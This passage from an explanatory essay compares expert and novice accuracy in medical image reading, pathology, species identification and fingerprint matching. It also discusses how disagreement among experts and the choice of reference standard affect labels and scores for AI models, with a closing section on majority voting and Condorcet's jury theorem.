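If shown one tumor slice and one clear slice, a judge with the novices' d′ would pick out the tumor about 84 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the medical students and 98 percent for the experts. All three groups leaned slightly toward answering "clear", and this bias did not differ significantly between them. The experts' advantage therefore came from telling the slices apart better.

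Untrained people did far better on these slices than with fingerprints, where the novices' d′ was 0.48. Some of the tumors were obvious, and all 35 participants judged three of the slices correctly. How far lay people fall behind depends heavily on which images the researchers pick.

The experiment has other weaknesses besides having only seven experts. All 16 tumor-free slices came from the same healthy person, so a participant could have done well by learning to recognize that one brain. Participants also didn't have to point to the tumor, and Crowe and colleagues accept that some answers may have been correct for the wrong reason.

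### Confidence when cases get harder

The experts in the brain-scan study were more confident and more often right. Doctors find it harder to become less confident when a case is beyond their ability.

In an online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3 percent of the easier cases right and 5.8 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports the same pattern in medical interns, and *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports it in dentists and dental students judging mouth lesions.

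| | Accuracy, easier cases | Accuracy, harder cases | Confidence, easier cases | Confidence, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General internists | 55.3% | 5.8% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Medical interns | 65% | 40% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Dentists and dental students | 69.8% | 34.9% | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Confidence falls in all three groups, but by just under one point out of ten, whether accuracy falls by 25 percentage points or by 50. The dental figures somewhat exaggerate this mismatch because they compare the best and worst of seven cases, picked after the results were in. The internists' figures don't have this flaw, since earlier work had already sorted their cases by difficulty.

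Among the interns, differences in confidence accounted for 18 percent of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2 percent on difficult ones. Feedback raised the figure for easy cases from 6 percent to as much as 22 percent, but made no difference on difficult ones. This matters in a clinic because the more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover that they were wrong.

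Overconfidence can be measured more exactly when people state their confidence as a percentage. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed medical students, dermatology residents (doctors training in the specialty) and board-certified dermatologists 50 photographs of skin conditions with biopsy-supported diagnoses. Participants chose one of three possible answers for each photograph and stated their confidence. The students' average confidence exceeded their success rate by 14.8 percentage points. The gap was 5.5 points for the residents and 6.3 for the certified dermatologists, and these two groups had similar success rates.

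Helm and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated a person's right answers from the wrong ones. They used a statistic called gamma. One takes every pair made up of a right and a wrong answer by the same person, leaves out the ties, and counts how often the right answer got the higher confidence:

gamma = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / (all pairs counted)

Gamma averaged 0.35 for certified dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for students. This means the right answer had the higher confidence in about 68, 62 and 54 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The difference between dermatologists and residents was not statistically significant. Certified dermatologists clearly did better than residents on only one measure, which was how closely their next step, such as ordering a test or doing nothing, followed their confidence.

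Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In 12.1 percent of the answers about these photographs, participants chose the wrong diagnosis and recommended doing nothing. They had no patient history and no dermatoscope, the lighted magnifier dermatologists use to examine a mole, so this figure does not measure the error rate in ordinary practice.

Experience can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues, 2025), 157 dermatologists and residents judged dermatoscope images of pigmented marks on the face. Those with less than a year of practice with the instrument were confident in 28 percent of their judgments, compared with 64.5 percent for those with more than eight years. But when choosing among six diagnoses, the less experienced group was right 47.7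 percent of the time and the more experienced group 49.1 percent.

Confidence still helped predict whether a particular answer was right. On the simpler question of whether a mark was malignant, confident judgments were right 78.1 percent of the time and unconfident ones 61.4 percent. Confident judgments were about equally accurate at every level of experience, between 76 and 80 percent. As in the face-comparison experiments, confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to check than for deciding which judge to trust.

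### How far specialists disagree

Other doctors usually treat a pathologist's reading of a biopsy as the final word on whether a patient has breast cancer. To test how consistent these readings are, researchers gave each of 115 pathologists in eight US states 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy. They compared the pathologists' diagnoses with reference diagnoses from three experts, chosen for their international reputation in breast pathology. According to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, each expert first read every slide alone. When they disagreed about a slide, they re-examined it together through a microscope with several eyepieces and discussed it until they agreed on a diagnosis.

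The pathologists matched the panel in 96 percent of their readings of invasive cancer and 87 percent of their readings of harmless tissue. They matched it in 84 percent of readings of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and in 48 percent of readings of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. Atypia signals a higher risk of cancer later. Pathologists chose a less serious diagnosis than the panel in 35 percent of atypia readings, which can leave a woman without the extra monitoring she needs. They chose a more serious one in 17 percent, which can lead to unnecessary treatment.

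Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel 75.3 percent of the time. Agreement is probably higher in everyday work, because atypia made up 30 percent of the test set but only 4 to 10 percent of ordinary breast biopsies. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those who read at least 20. Pathologists with specialist training or a reputation among their colleagues as breast experts agreed 79 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the rest, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

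The panel's members disagreed too. Working alone, they were unanimous on 180 of the 240 biopsies. Their separate readings matched the final diagnosis 90.3 percent of the time overall and 80 percent of the time for atypia. Even these figures overstate their accuracy, because the members decided the final diagnosis themselves.

Dermatologists have a similar problem with the small visible details they use to diagnose moles. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) began with 31 features from an international list, such as regular dots, irregular dots and several kinds of pigment network. Twenty experts, chosen for at least ten years of experience and contributions to research or teaching, marked the features they saw in 248 images, with five experts judging each image.

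The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 80 percent of images and chance alone would give 50 percent, κ is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Agreement was poor to moderate for all but seven of the 31 features, so the researchers merged similar features into nine groups. They then dropped three groups that still had very poor agreement and too few clear examples. For the remaining six, the typical κ between two experts ranged from 0.30 for dots to 0.77 for blood vessels. A mostly non-specialist crowd later had difficulty with much the same features.

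Clinicians had submitted these images as excellent examples of particular features, so disagreement on ordinary photographs is likely to be worse. Merging the features can also make labels less useful, even as it makes them more reliable. For example, the label "network" doesn't record whether the network was typical or atypical, a distinction that dermatologists use when they look for melanoma.

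### The ladder of reference standards

When experts disagree this much, a developer has to decide whose answer counts as correct before measuring a medical AI model. The options, roughly from least to most expensive, are one reader's answer, the majority answer among several readers, the answer readers agree on after discussing the case, a biopsy result, and what later happens to the patient.

Using a single reader costs the least, but that reader's mistakes become part of the answer key. For a public competition in 2018, one clinician marked five features in 2,595 images of skin lesions. The 23 programs that entered did very badly, and Kentley and colleagues think the single clinician's labels were the likely reason.

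*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) directly compares the next two levels of expertise in grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-point scale from no disease to the most advanced stage. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three gave the same grade.

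By the standard of this final consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist working alone had caught between 74 and 82 percent of them. A majority vote of the three had caught 88.1 percent and missed 25 photographs, 22 of which it had graded as showing no disease. In their discussions, the specialists found tiny swellings in blood vessels that some of them had overlooked, and recognized that some marks came from dust or the camera lens. They also found that the written definitions were ambiguous in places, and agreed on more precise ones.

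Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs and individually caught 75 to 76 percent of the moderate or worse cases. The specialists were only slightly better when working alone, even though the standard was the consensus they later reached themselves. Discussion seems to have helped more than the specialists' extra training did. But part of the gain from discussion is agreement on a cutoff, and three other specialists might have chosen a different one. A confident member can also talk the others into a mistake.

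Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of an AI model against both standards. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen diseased photograph as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Model version | AUC, majority of specialists | AUC, consensus after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
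| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The first two versions score higher against the majority than against the consensus, and the final version scores the same against both. The apparent progress between the second and third versions therefore depends on the standard, with the AUC rising by 0.008 against the majority and by 0.026 against the consensus. A team with only majority labels might have decided that the last round of work was barely worthwhile.

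The final model had an advantage on the consensus standard, though. Its developers had chosen its settings using 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded through the same kind of discussion, so they had fitted the model to this way of grading before they tested it. These photographs made up only 0.22 percent of the development set, and the other 1.6 million or so had grades that took less effort to obtain. This approach made good use of scarce experts, and other teams have reason to copy it. The developers had also added training data and changed the model's design, so the results cannot show how much the consensus grades contributed.

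Both skin studies relied on tissue diagnoses because a biopsy gives information that no photograph contains, but a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. A dermatologist's answer about a mole may be scored against one pathologist's opinion, which can be about as uncertain for borderline tissue as the breast readings of atypia. Pathologists can use a panel too. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes a program for sorting breast biopsies that relied on the consensus of three pathologists. A perfect score on such a test means that the program agrees with those three people. There is no evidence that the panel in the 115-pathologist study predicted patients' later health better than the pathologists it was used to grade.

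Biopsies also limit which patients a test can include, because doctors take them mainly when something looks suspicious. In the collection from which Cartocci and colleagues drew their images, 42 percent of the marks were melanomas, a far higher share than among marks on people's faces in general. Accuracy on such a collection is weak evidence of accuracy on the many harmless marks that nobody would biopsy.

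The patient's later outcome is the closest of these standards to ground truth, but it can take years to learn, and treatment can change it. If a surgeon removes a suspicious patch, nobody finds out whether it would have become cancer. Even a known outcome may not show whether a slide was read correctly. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish specialists re-read ten difficult biopsies that had first been reported as showing a form of atypia. In every case, doctors had later removed more tissue and found neither atypia nor cancer, and the next mammogram was normal. This does not prove the first reports wrong. The original biopsy could have removed all of the abnormal cells, and most people with a raised risk of a disease do not develop it within a year.

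Because the choice of reference standard can change a model's score, buyers need to know which one the developer used. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. It recommends, but does not require, that a device's labeling describe the criteria and expertise used to set the reference standard for both the development data and the test data. The FDA (2026) has since asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before they go on sale. Those devices may write advice or summaries, which can't be checked against a biopsy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

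### Training a model on different doctors' labels

The choice of doctor also matters for training. In *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023) wanted to label a very large collection of brain scans at a London hospital. Neuroradiologists had already written a report on each scan, so the researchers trained a program to label the scans from these reports. People first labeled the training examples by hand, using the reports rather than the scans.

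The researchers trained one version of the program to separate normal from abnormal reports using a neuroradiologist's labels, and another using the labels of a neurologist who had ten years of clinical experience involving brain scans and had trained for the task with the research team for six months. The first version reached an F1 score of 0.90 and the second 0.76 when tested against labels that neuroradiologists had agreed on. On a harder task with 12 categories of disease, a version trained on a junior radiologist's labels reached 0.71, which was also lower than with neuroradiologists' labels.

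F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reports the program flags as abnormal that really are abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal reports that it flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a program cannot do well just by flagging everything. But readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind of mistake a program makes. Benger and colleagues compared the two versions at a setting where recall was fixed at 90 percent. If the published scores refer to that setting, precision was 90 percent with the neuroradiologist's labels and about 66 percent with the neurologist's. For every 100 abnormal reports, both versions would find 90, but the first would raise 10 false alarms and the second about 47. Benger and colleagues worry that poor labels could push a sick patient to the back of the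 queue. On these figures, the immediate harm would instead be that more healthy people are flagged.

The gap could have arisen in two ways. The neurologist may have misunderstood some reports. Neuroradiologists sometimes describe tiny bleeds only as spots of lost signal on one type of scan, and a doctor from another specialty could easily miss what that means. Or the neurologist may have understood the reports but counted more of them as abnormal, such as by including slight brain shrinkage that a neuroradiologist would consider normal for the patient's age. This would reflect a different view of what the label "abnormal" is for rather than a factual error, but it would lower the neurologist's score just as much because neuroradiologists wrote the answer key.

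The test probably favored the neuroradiologist somewhat, since that doctor shared a specialty and its habits with the people who set the standard, and may have been one of them. But the six months of joint meetings should have reduced differences in definition, so those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Researchers could check by showing the disputed reports to a mixed panel of neurologists and neuroradiologists, without revealing who gave which label, and asking whether each label was a mistake or a defensible reading.

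There was also only one labeler of each grade, so the comparison is between individuals as much as between professions. Benger and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend using only experts, arguing that if even a few non-experts do worse, that is enough to rule out using non-experts routinely. The same argument could rule out neuroradiologists, since a few of them might also label badly. Testing every candidate on the same set of reports with well-checked answers would identify weak labelers, expert or not, and admit a neurologist who did well.

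Even a perfect reading of a report can give the wrong label for a scan. When neuroradiologists labeled 500 scans directly from the images, their labels matched those taken from the reports 98.5 percent of the time on whether a scan was normal or abnormal. But the report labels identified only 69 percent of the scans with bleeding and 60 percent of those with abnormalities outside the brain. Radiologists write a report to answer another doctor's question, and they often leave out harmless findings that are irrelevant to it. In training data labeled from reports like these, about three in ten scans with bleeding would be marked as having none.

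## Naturalists compared with beginners

Biologists depend on volunteers for much of what they know about where wild species live. About 70,000 people in the United Kingdom send in sightings each year, and researchers rarely question whether the volunteers named the species correctly. *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016) tested both groups on bumblebees to see whether specialists would do better.

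The seven experts came from a national bumblebee charity and had between 1 and 15 years of experience. They could name 20.7 British species from memory on average. The 40 non-experts, half of whom had a background in nature conservation, could name fewer than one on average. Everyone judged 20 pairs of color drawings from two field guides. Ten pairs showed the same species drawn by different artists, and the other ten showed different species. Participants answered "same", "different" or "don't know", with no time limit, and went through the set three times.

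The experts were right 56 percent of the time, and all the groups scored between 54 and 57 percent. The experts were wrong on 33 percent of trials and said "don't know" on 11 percent. Non-experts with a conservation background were wrong on 42 percent, and both groups of non-experts said "don't know" less than 5 percent of the time. Excluding "don't know" answers, the experts were right 63 percent of the time and the conservation group about 57 percent. With only seven experts, a gap that small could easily be luck, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

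Across all 47 people, those with more years of experience said "don't know" more often (r = 0.54) and gave fewer wrong answers. This looks like the handwriting examiners' caution, but Austen and colleagues warn that a few extreme scores may have produced the pattern.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

The experts were significantly more likely than the non-experts to give the same answer to a pair all three times, but not significantly more likely to give the right answer all three times.

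Someone who guesses will change answers from one round to the next, while someone who follows a rule will repeat them, even if the rule is wrong. Across all participants, 42 percent of decisions were right in all three rounds and 27 percent were wrong in all three. Asking one person the same question repeatedly removes careless slips but not these consistent mistakes. A developer who screened annotators by repeating questions would have preferred the bumblebee experts and gained little or no accuracy.

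Austen and colleagues found that people who were more consistent were also more often consistently right (r = 0.72). This correlation overstates the link between consistency and accuracy, because answers that were right three times count toward both measures. Austen and colleagues also cite a study of specialists in dinoflagellates, a kind of plankton, who named 72 percent of specimens correctly. The specialists with field experience were highly consistent in both their right and wrong identifications.

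These results do not show that bumblebee experts cannot identify bumblebees. Two artists may draw the same species from specimens that differ in age or fading, and a drawing on a screen does not show flight season, behavior or location. Every group got fewer than half of the different-species pairs right, and a test that is nearly impossible for everyone is a poor measure of who is better. Experts do better on some other animals. *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation* reports that experts made one-third fewer classification errors than non-experts when telling individual snow leopards apart in photographs.

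### Licensed to survey newts

British law protects the great crested newt, and anyone who surveys for it needs a license. Applicants must supply a reference from a current license holder but do not have to show that they can identify newts. In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) asked 17 license holders to sort 80 photographs by species and name each group. The set included 20 photographs of each of four species found in Britain.

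The license holders matched the answer key on 83 percent of photographs on average, but individual scores ranged from 44 to 94 percent, even though all 17 had rated their own skill as "good" or "very good". The only one who claimed to be worse than other surveyors scored 81 percent overall. When this person assigned a photograph to one of the four species, the answer was correct 95 percent of the time, the highest rate of anyone. Experience did not significantly predict accuracy, but the correlation was 0.43 and would have needed to reach about 0.48 to be significant with so few people, so a moderate benefit from experience is still quite possible.

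The license holders did best on the species their license covers, correctly naming 96 percent of the great crested newts. They correctly named 69 percent of the palmate newts and mistook nearly a quarter for the smooth newt, a close relative. The reputation behind the license may therefore be a fair guide to how well holders identify great crested newts but a poor guide to how well they identify similar species. The study included no beginners, so it cannot show how much better license holders would have done than them.

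The researchers built the answer key by searching the web for each species by its Latin name and accepting the label on the page where they found the photograph. They preferred pages from conservation groups and other recognized organizations. Some labels could be wrong, but the 17 people never all agreed on a name that contradicted a label, as they might have if the key contained obvious errors.

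### Lynx or bobcat?

The comparison can depend heavily on the photographs and on a little training, as a dispute over two North American wild cats shows. Canada lynx have larger paws and longer legs than bobcats, and a solid black tail tip, while a bobcat's tail is longer and white underneath. Gooliaff and Hodges (2018), in *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, sent photographs from the public in British Columbia to 27 biologists, chosen because they had worked with at least one of the two species. The biologists classified each photograph as "bobcat", "lynx" or "unknown".

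The biologists' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two judges. They were unanimous on 24 percent of the photographs. On 39 percent, at least one biologist said "bobcat" and another said "lynx". When they judged 40 of the photographs again ten weeks later, they changed seven answers on average. Their average agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.67, not much higher than their agreement with one another on the same photographs (0.55 the first time and 0.63 the second). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from biologists being unsure about hard photographs rather than from firmly held differences of opinion.

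In reply, Thornton, King and colleagues (2019), in *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts*, gave 56 undergraduates a booklet to consult and a 15-minute lecture on telling the two cats apart. The students then identified 40 animals. Their kappa was 0.89 on photographs of ordinary quality and 0.87 when ten poor sets were included.

| | Biologists (27) | Students (56) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of each animal | 1 | 3 to 5 |
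| Training before the test | None | Lecture and booklet |
| Fleiss' kappa, all photographs | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| "Unknown" answers | 11% | 0% |
| Definite answers counted as wrong | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Answer key | The biologists' own majority | The researchers' identifications |

The kappas are far apart, but the error rates are almost the same. A simple model helps to explain why. Suppose there are equal numbers of both cats, each judge is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody may answer "unknown". Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is one half, so

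κ = (p² + (1 − p)² − ½) / ½ = (2p − 1)²

The students matched the answer key 96.6 percent of the time. At that accuracy, the model gives a κ of 0.87, which is what Thornton and colleagues measured. In the same model, a κ of 0.64 would mean that the biologists were right only 90 percent of the time. But the model leaves out "unknown" answers, and whenever one biologist said "unknown" and another named a cat, it was counted as a disagreement in κ. Much of the difference in κ probably reflects the biologists' willingness to answer "unknown".

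That does not make the two groups equally skilled. The biologists' 3.8 percent is a minimum because it assumes their majority was always right, and they had already declined some of the hardest photographs. The students answered everything, but their task was easier because they saw several photographs in a row, and a cat that faces the camera in one often shows its tail in the next. Thornton and colleagues placed their cameras beside roads and trails, and fewer than 3 percent of their sequences lacked a side view.

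The students' answer key was also expert opinion, since Thornton and two graduate students had identified the animals. The lecture taught features that experts use, so if the researchers had misidentified an animal by relying on its tail, well-taught students would have tended to make the same mistake and be marked correct. Neither team confirmed the species from DNA, but Gooliaff and Hodges had 102 photographs from places where only one of the two cats is known to live. On those, the biologists' majority never named the wrong cat, and about 4 percent of their individual definite answers were wrong.

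In reply, Gooliaff and Hodges (2019) point out in *Error rates in wildlife image classification* that nobody tested the students on single photographs, which made up about half of the sightings that the public had sent to the two researchers. They still expect untrained students to do worse than biologists on the same photographs. That may well be right, but Thornton and colleagues did not test untrained students. The obvious experiment would train half of the biologists and half of the students, then give everyone the same photographs of animals identified by DNA.

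Training probably would have helped some of the biologists. Nine of the 27 identified a bobcat in one photograph as a lynx, even though the white underside of its tail was plainly visible, according to Thornton and colleagues. Some biologists had worked with only one of the species and may never have needed to tell them apart. Fifteen minutes of instruction on the exact question can evidently make up for much missing experience, at least when someone already knows which features matter and the photographs show them.

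Even a 3 or 4 percent error rate can be too high at the edge of a species' range. A few mistakes matter little where both cats are common, but Gooliaff and Hodges calculate that misidentifying just a few of their northernmost bobcats would have moved the range boundary a couple of hundred kilometers south.

### Seeing what one expects

Knowledge of where animals live can mislead as well as help. In 2016 someone photographed a cat near Prince George, farther north than anyone had confirmed a bobcat. Eight local biologists split evenly between bobcat and lynx. Gooliaff and Hodges later showed the 27 biologists in their study another photograph of the same animal without saying where it came from, and 26 said "bobcat" and one said "unknown". The local biologists who said lynx may have been wrong because they did not expect bobcats there. The second photograph may also have been clearer, since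 small changes in an animal's pose changed the majority answer in two other cases.

Birdwatchers make the opposite mistake and report rare species that are not there. *Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality* (Farmer, Leonard and Horn, 2012) describes an online test built from recordings of rare and common birds with similar calls. Volunteers who rated themselves as experts made fewer errors overall than those who claimed moderate skill. But the experts' false reports were more often of rare species, while those of the moderately skilled were more often of common ones.

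In a later study with similar results, *Seeing rare birds where there are none*, Bouillard, White and colleagues showed 2,697 people 24 pictures of six common British birds, including the robin and the house sparrow. Self-rated novices named 35 percent correctly and self-rated experts 95 percent. The quiz's title and introduction stated that the birds were common in Britain, yet 113 people named at least one bird that is rare there or has never occurred there in the wild. These 113 people rated their own expertise higher than the other participants rated theirs. One of their answers was the Scottish crossbill, which nobody can identify by sight alone.

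This is partly because experts know more species names and are more alert to the possibility that an ordinary-looking bird is unusual. A beginner who has never heard of a red-flanked bluetail, for example, cannot mistake a robin for one. People who named rarities were also more likely to have used a bird guide or website, which would show them more species.

Birders may also want to find rarities, because many keep lists of every species they have seen. Bouillard and colleagues suggest this motive but did not test it. Farmer and colleagues offered some volunteers a reward for detecting rare species, but it had no significant effect on the pattern of errors. This does not settle the question, because a reward in an online test may motivate people less than the thrill of seeing a new bird. So far, the evidence supports expectation more than reward as an explanation for the errors.

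An expert's report of a rare bird can be unreliable even if the expert rarely makes mistakes. Suppose ten birds in 10,000 belong to a rare species, and an expert recognizes nine of them but also mistakes one in every thousand common birds for the rare one. The expert then makes about ten false reports, so more than half of the "rare" labels are wrong, even though the expert is right about 99.9 percent of all the birds.

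Asking experts how sure they are would not resolve this. In the test by Farmer and colleagues, confidence rose with skill, but people who believed their records were free of errors were mistaken in that belief about 73 percent of the time, with no clear difference between skill levels. Skill also does not always grow with practice. In *Observer error in citizen ornithology*, Farmer (2012) found from North American survey records that people who worked alone tended to detect more birds over their first five years and fewer after that, and attributed the decline to aging.

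### Two-thirds of the crowd

The largest test of naturalists' labels comes from iNaturalist, a website and app where people upload photographs of wild organisms and any user can suggest a name. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that the site gives experts no extra weight. A record normally becomes "Research Grade" when it has details such as a date and place, and at least two identifications, more than two-thirds of which agree on the species. Two matching names are therefore enough, but if one person disagrees, at least three others must agree.

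Researchers then download millions of these records. iNaturalist also trains an image-recognition model on its users' observations, and the model suggests names to users. Two people who accept the same suggestion have not identified the organism independently, yet the name they agreed on can become a training label for the model.

Since January 2024, iNaturalist has run a series of experiments to estimate what share of its records are correct. In each, it asks users experienced in identifying the relevant species to check a random sample. In the first two rounds, with 1,000 observations each, the estimates for Research Grade records were 95 and 97 percent correct. The third round, described by iNaturalist (2024), used 10,000 observations and more than 2,750 validators. Its estimate was 95 percent, as was that of a fourth round of the same size. Callaghan and colleagues cite a 2025 round in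 which 91 percent of Research Grade records were confirmed as correct, 1 percent were wrong and 8 percent were uncertain. The drop from 95 percent came from an increase in uncertain records.

Common species dominate these averages. In the third round, accuracy was only 81 percent for common European fungi, and even after four rounds, iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) describes the samples of rare species as too small for confident estimates. *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum discussion of the sixth version from early 2026, reports the lowest accuracy for species or groups with 100 or fewer observations. A collection can be 95 percent correct and still contain a category in which almost every label is wrong, like the black-footed ferret category in ImageNet.

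The estimates also depend on how validators are chosen. In the second round, people qualified if they had made at least three "improving" identifications of that species or group on the same continent. An identification counts as improving when it moves a record toward a name that the community then accepts, so validators qualify by agreeing with the people whose work they will check. From the fourth round, iNaturalist looked for validators with experience in the same country when possible. In a large country, they can still receive records from regions they don't know well. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a user who mostly identifies plants in Tasmania reports receiving plants and animals from all over Australia.

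iNaturalist treats the validators' answers as correct. In support, it notes that in the first two rounds validators contradicted one another on fewer than 2 percent of observations, and that each observation had about four validators in the second. It sees no reason why their mistakes should make the site look more accurate than it is. But validators could see the names that others had already given. Someone who is unsure and goes along with the existing name will hide an error, and four people who do so will look like four independent confirmations. A blind test, with the names removed, would show how much this matters, and iNaturalist accepts that it would need one to measure the validators' skill.

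Some users distrust validators chosen for their reputation on the site and would prefer people with outside credentials. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes how experts reviewed plant records from the state. They added more than 5,000 new Research Grade identifications and narrowed more than 2,400 coarse identifications to a species. Experts can evidently improve the records a good deal, but we can't tell from these counts how many of the existing Research Grade names were wrong.

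### Experts who sort trees differently

Sometimes a label becomes outdated even though nobody misidentified the animal. One validator in iNaturalist's fourth round found a giraffe record that had gone back from species to genus because taxonomists had split one giraffe species into four.

Experts working at the same time can also use different categories because their jobs require it. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance workers to sort trees into groups. The taxonomists and maintenance workers relied on the trees' biology, though they weighted particular physical features differently. The landscape workers grouped trees by their uses in a landscape.

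The landscape workers had sorted the trees by use because that suited their work, not because they were ignorant of biology. When the researchers asked all three groups which trees were likely to share a property, such as a disease, the landscape workers did not use their use-based groups to answer.

If a developer pooled these experts' answers, kappa would be low even if nobody had made a mistake. Giving the annotators more training would not raise it, and a majority label would mainly reflect which occupation supplied the most annotators.

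## When a majority of lay people matches an expert

When a question has one right answer, a majority label can be more accurate than most of the people who voted on it. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about when this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a choice between two answers and has two premises. The first is that every judge has the same chance of being right, and that chance is better than a coin toss. The second is that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both premises hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

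With three judges, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that a majority of 11 such judges would be right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right 98 percent of the time. Judges who are barely better than chance need much larger groups to be as accurate. If each is right 51 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right only 74 percent of the time.

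The theorem works just as strongly in reverse when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2 percent. As Goodin points out in a separate article, a 60–40 split means the average voter is right either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and one needs evidence beyond the vote count to decide which.

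Independence is also hard to achieve. Annotators who never meet still see the same photograph, and an odd camera angle can fool many of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which a judge's chance of being right varies from case to case. A very large group then gets the easy cases right and the misleading ones wrong. A case is misleading if a typical judge does worse than chance on it. ImageNet's ferret photographs were misleading in this sense for people who knew only the pet, so another hundred voters would probably have approved them too.

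### Pooling fingerprint decisions

*Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) tested whether groups of novices could perform as well as fingerprint examiners. The researchers recruited 36 examiners from four Australian police organizations and 36 novices, mostly students. Everyone judged 24 pairs of prints from the same finger and 24 from different fingers. The different-finger pairs were lookalikes from Australia's national database, as in the 2011 experiment. Participants had 20 seconds for each of 44 pairs and unlimited time for the other four. They worked alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into groups of various sizes.

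The table shows the results for the untimed pairs. The last column applies the formula above to the figures for one person.

| | One person | Majority of three | Majority of three, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: false matches | 60% | 71% | 65% |
| Examiners: false matches | 2.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Novices: true matches recognized | 76% | 79% | 85% |
| Examiners: true matches recognized | 85% | 96% | 94% |

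The original article gave the false-match rate for three novices as 79 percent. *Correction* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2023) changed it to 71 percent.

The novices were worse than chance on lookalikes, and grouping them made them worse still, as the theorem predicts. But the sample is very small, because each person judged only two different-finger pairs without a time limit. That gives 72 answers per group and one trio for each of the 24 pairs. The 71 percent corresponds to 17 trios, and we would expect 15 or 16 if their errors were independent. A difference that small could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that novices share more errors than the formula assumes. The examiners made two false matches in 72 answers, so their trios would have made none unless both mistakes fell on the same pair.

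The 20-second answers are more informative because there are 11 times as many. Novices made false matches on half of the lookalikes, and a majority vote of 35 novices did no better. On true matches, the majority vote raised their success from 71 percent to about 90 percent. Together, the 35 novices therefore had a d′, the measure of discrimination, of about 1.3. A single examiner still discriminated better than the 35 novices, with a d′ of about 1.9, recognizing 71 percent of true matches and making false matches on 8.5 percent of lookalikes.

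Examiners gained from pooling too, mostly from the first nine people. Their false matches almost disappeared, but groups of any size recognized at most about 83 percent of the true matches. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 35 judges who were each right 71 percent of the time would have been correct more than 99 percent of the time. So about one matching pair in six must have misled most examiners into answering "different" after 20 seconds.

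Tangen and colleagues also tried two other rules for choosing a group's answer. One was to use the answer of the most confident person, meaning the one whose rating was furthest from the middle of the 12-point scale. If four people lean toward "same" and one is sure the prints are different, this rule gives "different". The other was to use the answer of the examiner with the most years of experience. Both rules, like the majority rule, beat the average individual. For examiners, the majority rule helped most, then confidence, then seniority. For novices, the majority rule was best under time pressure, but confidence was best without it, which fits the finding that a majority vote made their untimed false matches more common. The novices remained far behind the examiners under every rule.

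### A crowd that beat a dermatologist

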